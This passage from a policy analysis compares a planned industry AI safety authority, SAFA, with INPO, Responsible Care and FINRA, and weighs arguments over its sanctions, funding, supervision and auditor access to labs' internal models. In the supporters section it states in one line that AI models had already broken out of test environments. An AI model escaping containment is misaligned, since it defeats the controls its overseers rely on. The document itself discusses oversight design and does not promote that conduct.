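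### How SAFA compares with the precedents

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every US nuclear operator | Companies that chose to belong to one trade association | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers probably left out at first |
| Sanctions | Ratings shown to other operators, higher insurance costs, pressure on directors | Expulsion possible but not used | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None announced |
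| Government supervision | Not of INPO itself, but a regulator can close any plant | None of the programme | The SEC approves rules and reviews decisions | None planned |
| What members must disclose | Failures and near-misses, to INPO and through it to other operators | Their own assessments, to the association | Complaints, charges and other events, to FINRA; the public sees many of them | Safety incidents, to recipients not yet named |

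The companies based SAFA on FINRA, but the plan leaves out the compulsory membership and government supervision that give FINRA its power. FINRA is also an imperfect model because it has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas SAFA's main job would be to examine AI products before release. SAFA's functions are closer to INPO's, but INPO works alongside a regulator that licenses every member, and no US agency licenses frontier labs.

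If a lab could gain $50 million by skipping a required test, and SAFA would catch it one time in four, the penalty would have to cost the lab more than $200 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. An authority without legal powers could expel the lab or publish its failure, but either would cost the lab that much only if customers, insurers or officials cared a great deal about membership.

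The more effective expulsion is as a penalty, the more a refusal of membership harms a newcomer. INPO and FINRA reduce this problem by admitting every qualified company, and a firm that FINRA refuses can appeal to the SEC. SAFA would need an open admission rule and an outside appeal to do the same. It would also face a legal risk that FINRA mostly avoids, because an unsupervised group of competitors that expels a rival may have to defend itself against a boycott claim.

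SAFA could add most to the FMF by requiring members to report incidents, since the FMF lets them choose whether to disclose their own accidents. If SAFA shared the reports only among its founders, a small developer would learn no more than it does now. SAFA would serve the industry better by following INPO, which sends the lessons to every operator, and it could do this without publishing the reports or naming the lab.

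### Supporters and critics

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the government cannot act soon enough. Congress was deadlocked in the autumn of 2026, the federal plan had stalled, and models had already broken out of test environments. Few people outside the labs know how to test the most capable models, and Hassabis argued that substantial industry money was needed to attract these experts and pay for computing power. An industry body can also change its tests every few months, which is difficult for a regulator that must go through formal rule-making. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with questions left open.

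These are good reasons to start with an industry body, but weaker reasons to leave it unsupervised. The SEC supervises FINRA without writing its tests or hiring its inspectors. A small government office that could review SAFA's admissions, penalties and major rules would need far fewer technical staff than one that tested models itself.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with all three companies, so he has an interest in the answer. He has some grounds for concern, because the three competitors would choose the first leaders and could set the threshold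 before anyone else had a vote. But the companies have themselves published evidence of safety failures, which makes it harder to dismiss the effort as a pretext.

A person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions, which may not solve the problem. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The evidence from Responsible Care supports these doubts about routine faults that outsiders cannot see, but less clearly about accidents.

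In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding of a regulator to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry governors on its board, although the public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and use only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

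They also pointed out that labs currently decide, for each release, what evaluators may see. To catch another case like OpenAI's, SAFA's auditors would need guaranteed access to internal models, including those a lab does not plan to sell. That access would make SAFA a prime target for spies, since it would hold information about every covered lab's unreleased models. INPO and FINRA have never had to protect information quite like this.

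Other critics want the government to set the rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the labs, much as supervisors do inside large banks. This would solve the problems of coverage and sanctions, but it depends on legislation or executive action of the kind that had just failed.

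The plan would also leave foreign governments without a formal say. Stan reported that the EU and 21 national governments had asked in late September for international supervision of the most advanced AI. Nguyen and his co-authors expected allies to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. SAFA could admit Cohere or European developers, but a Canadian or French regulator could still see an incident report only if SAFA's rules or its own country's law gave it access.
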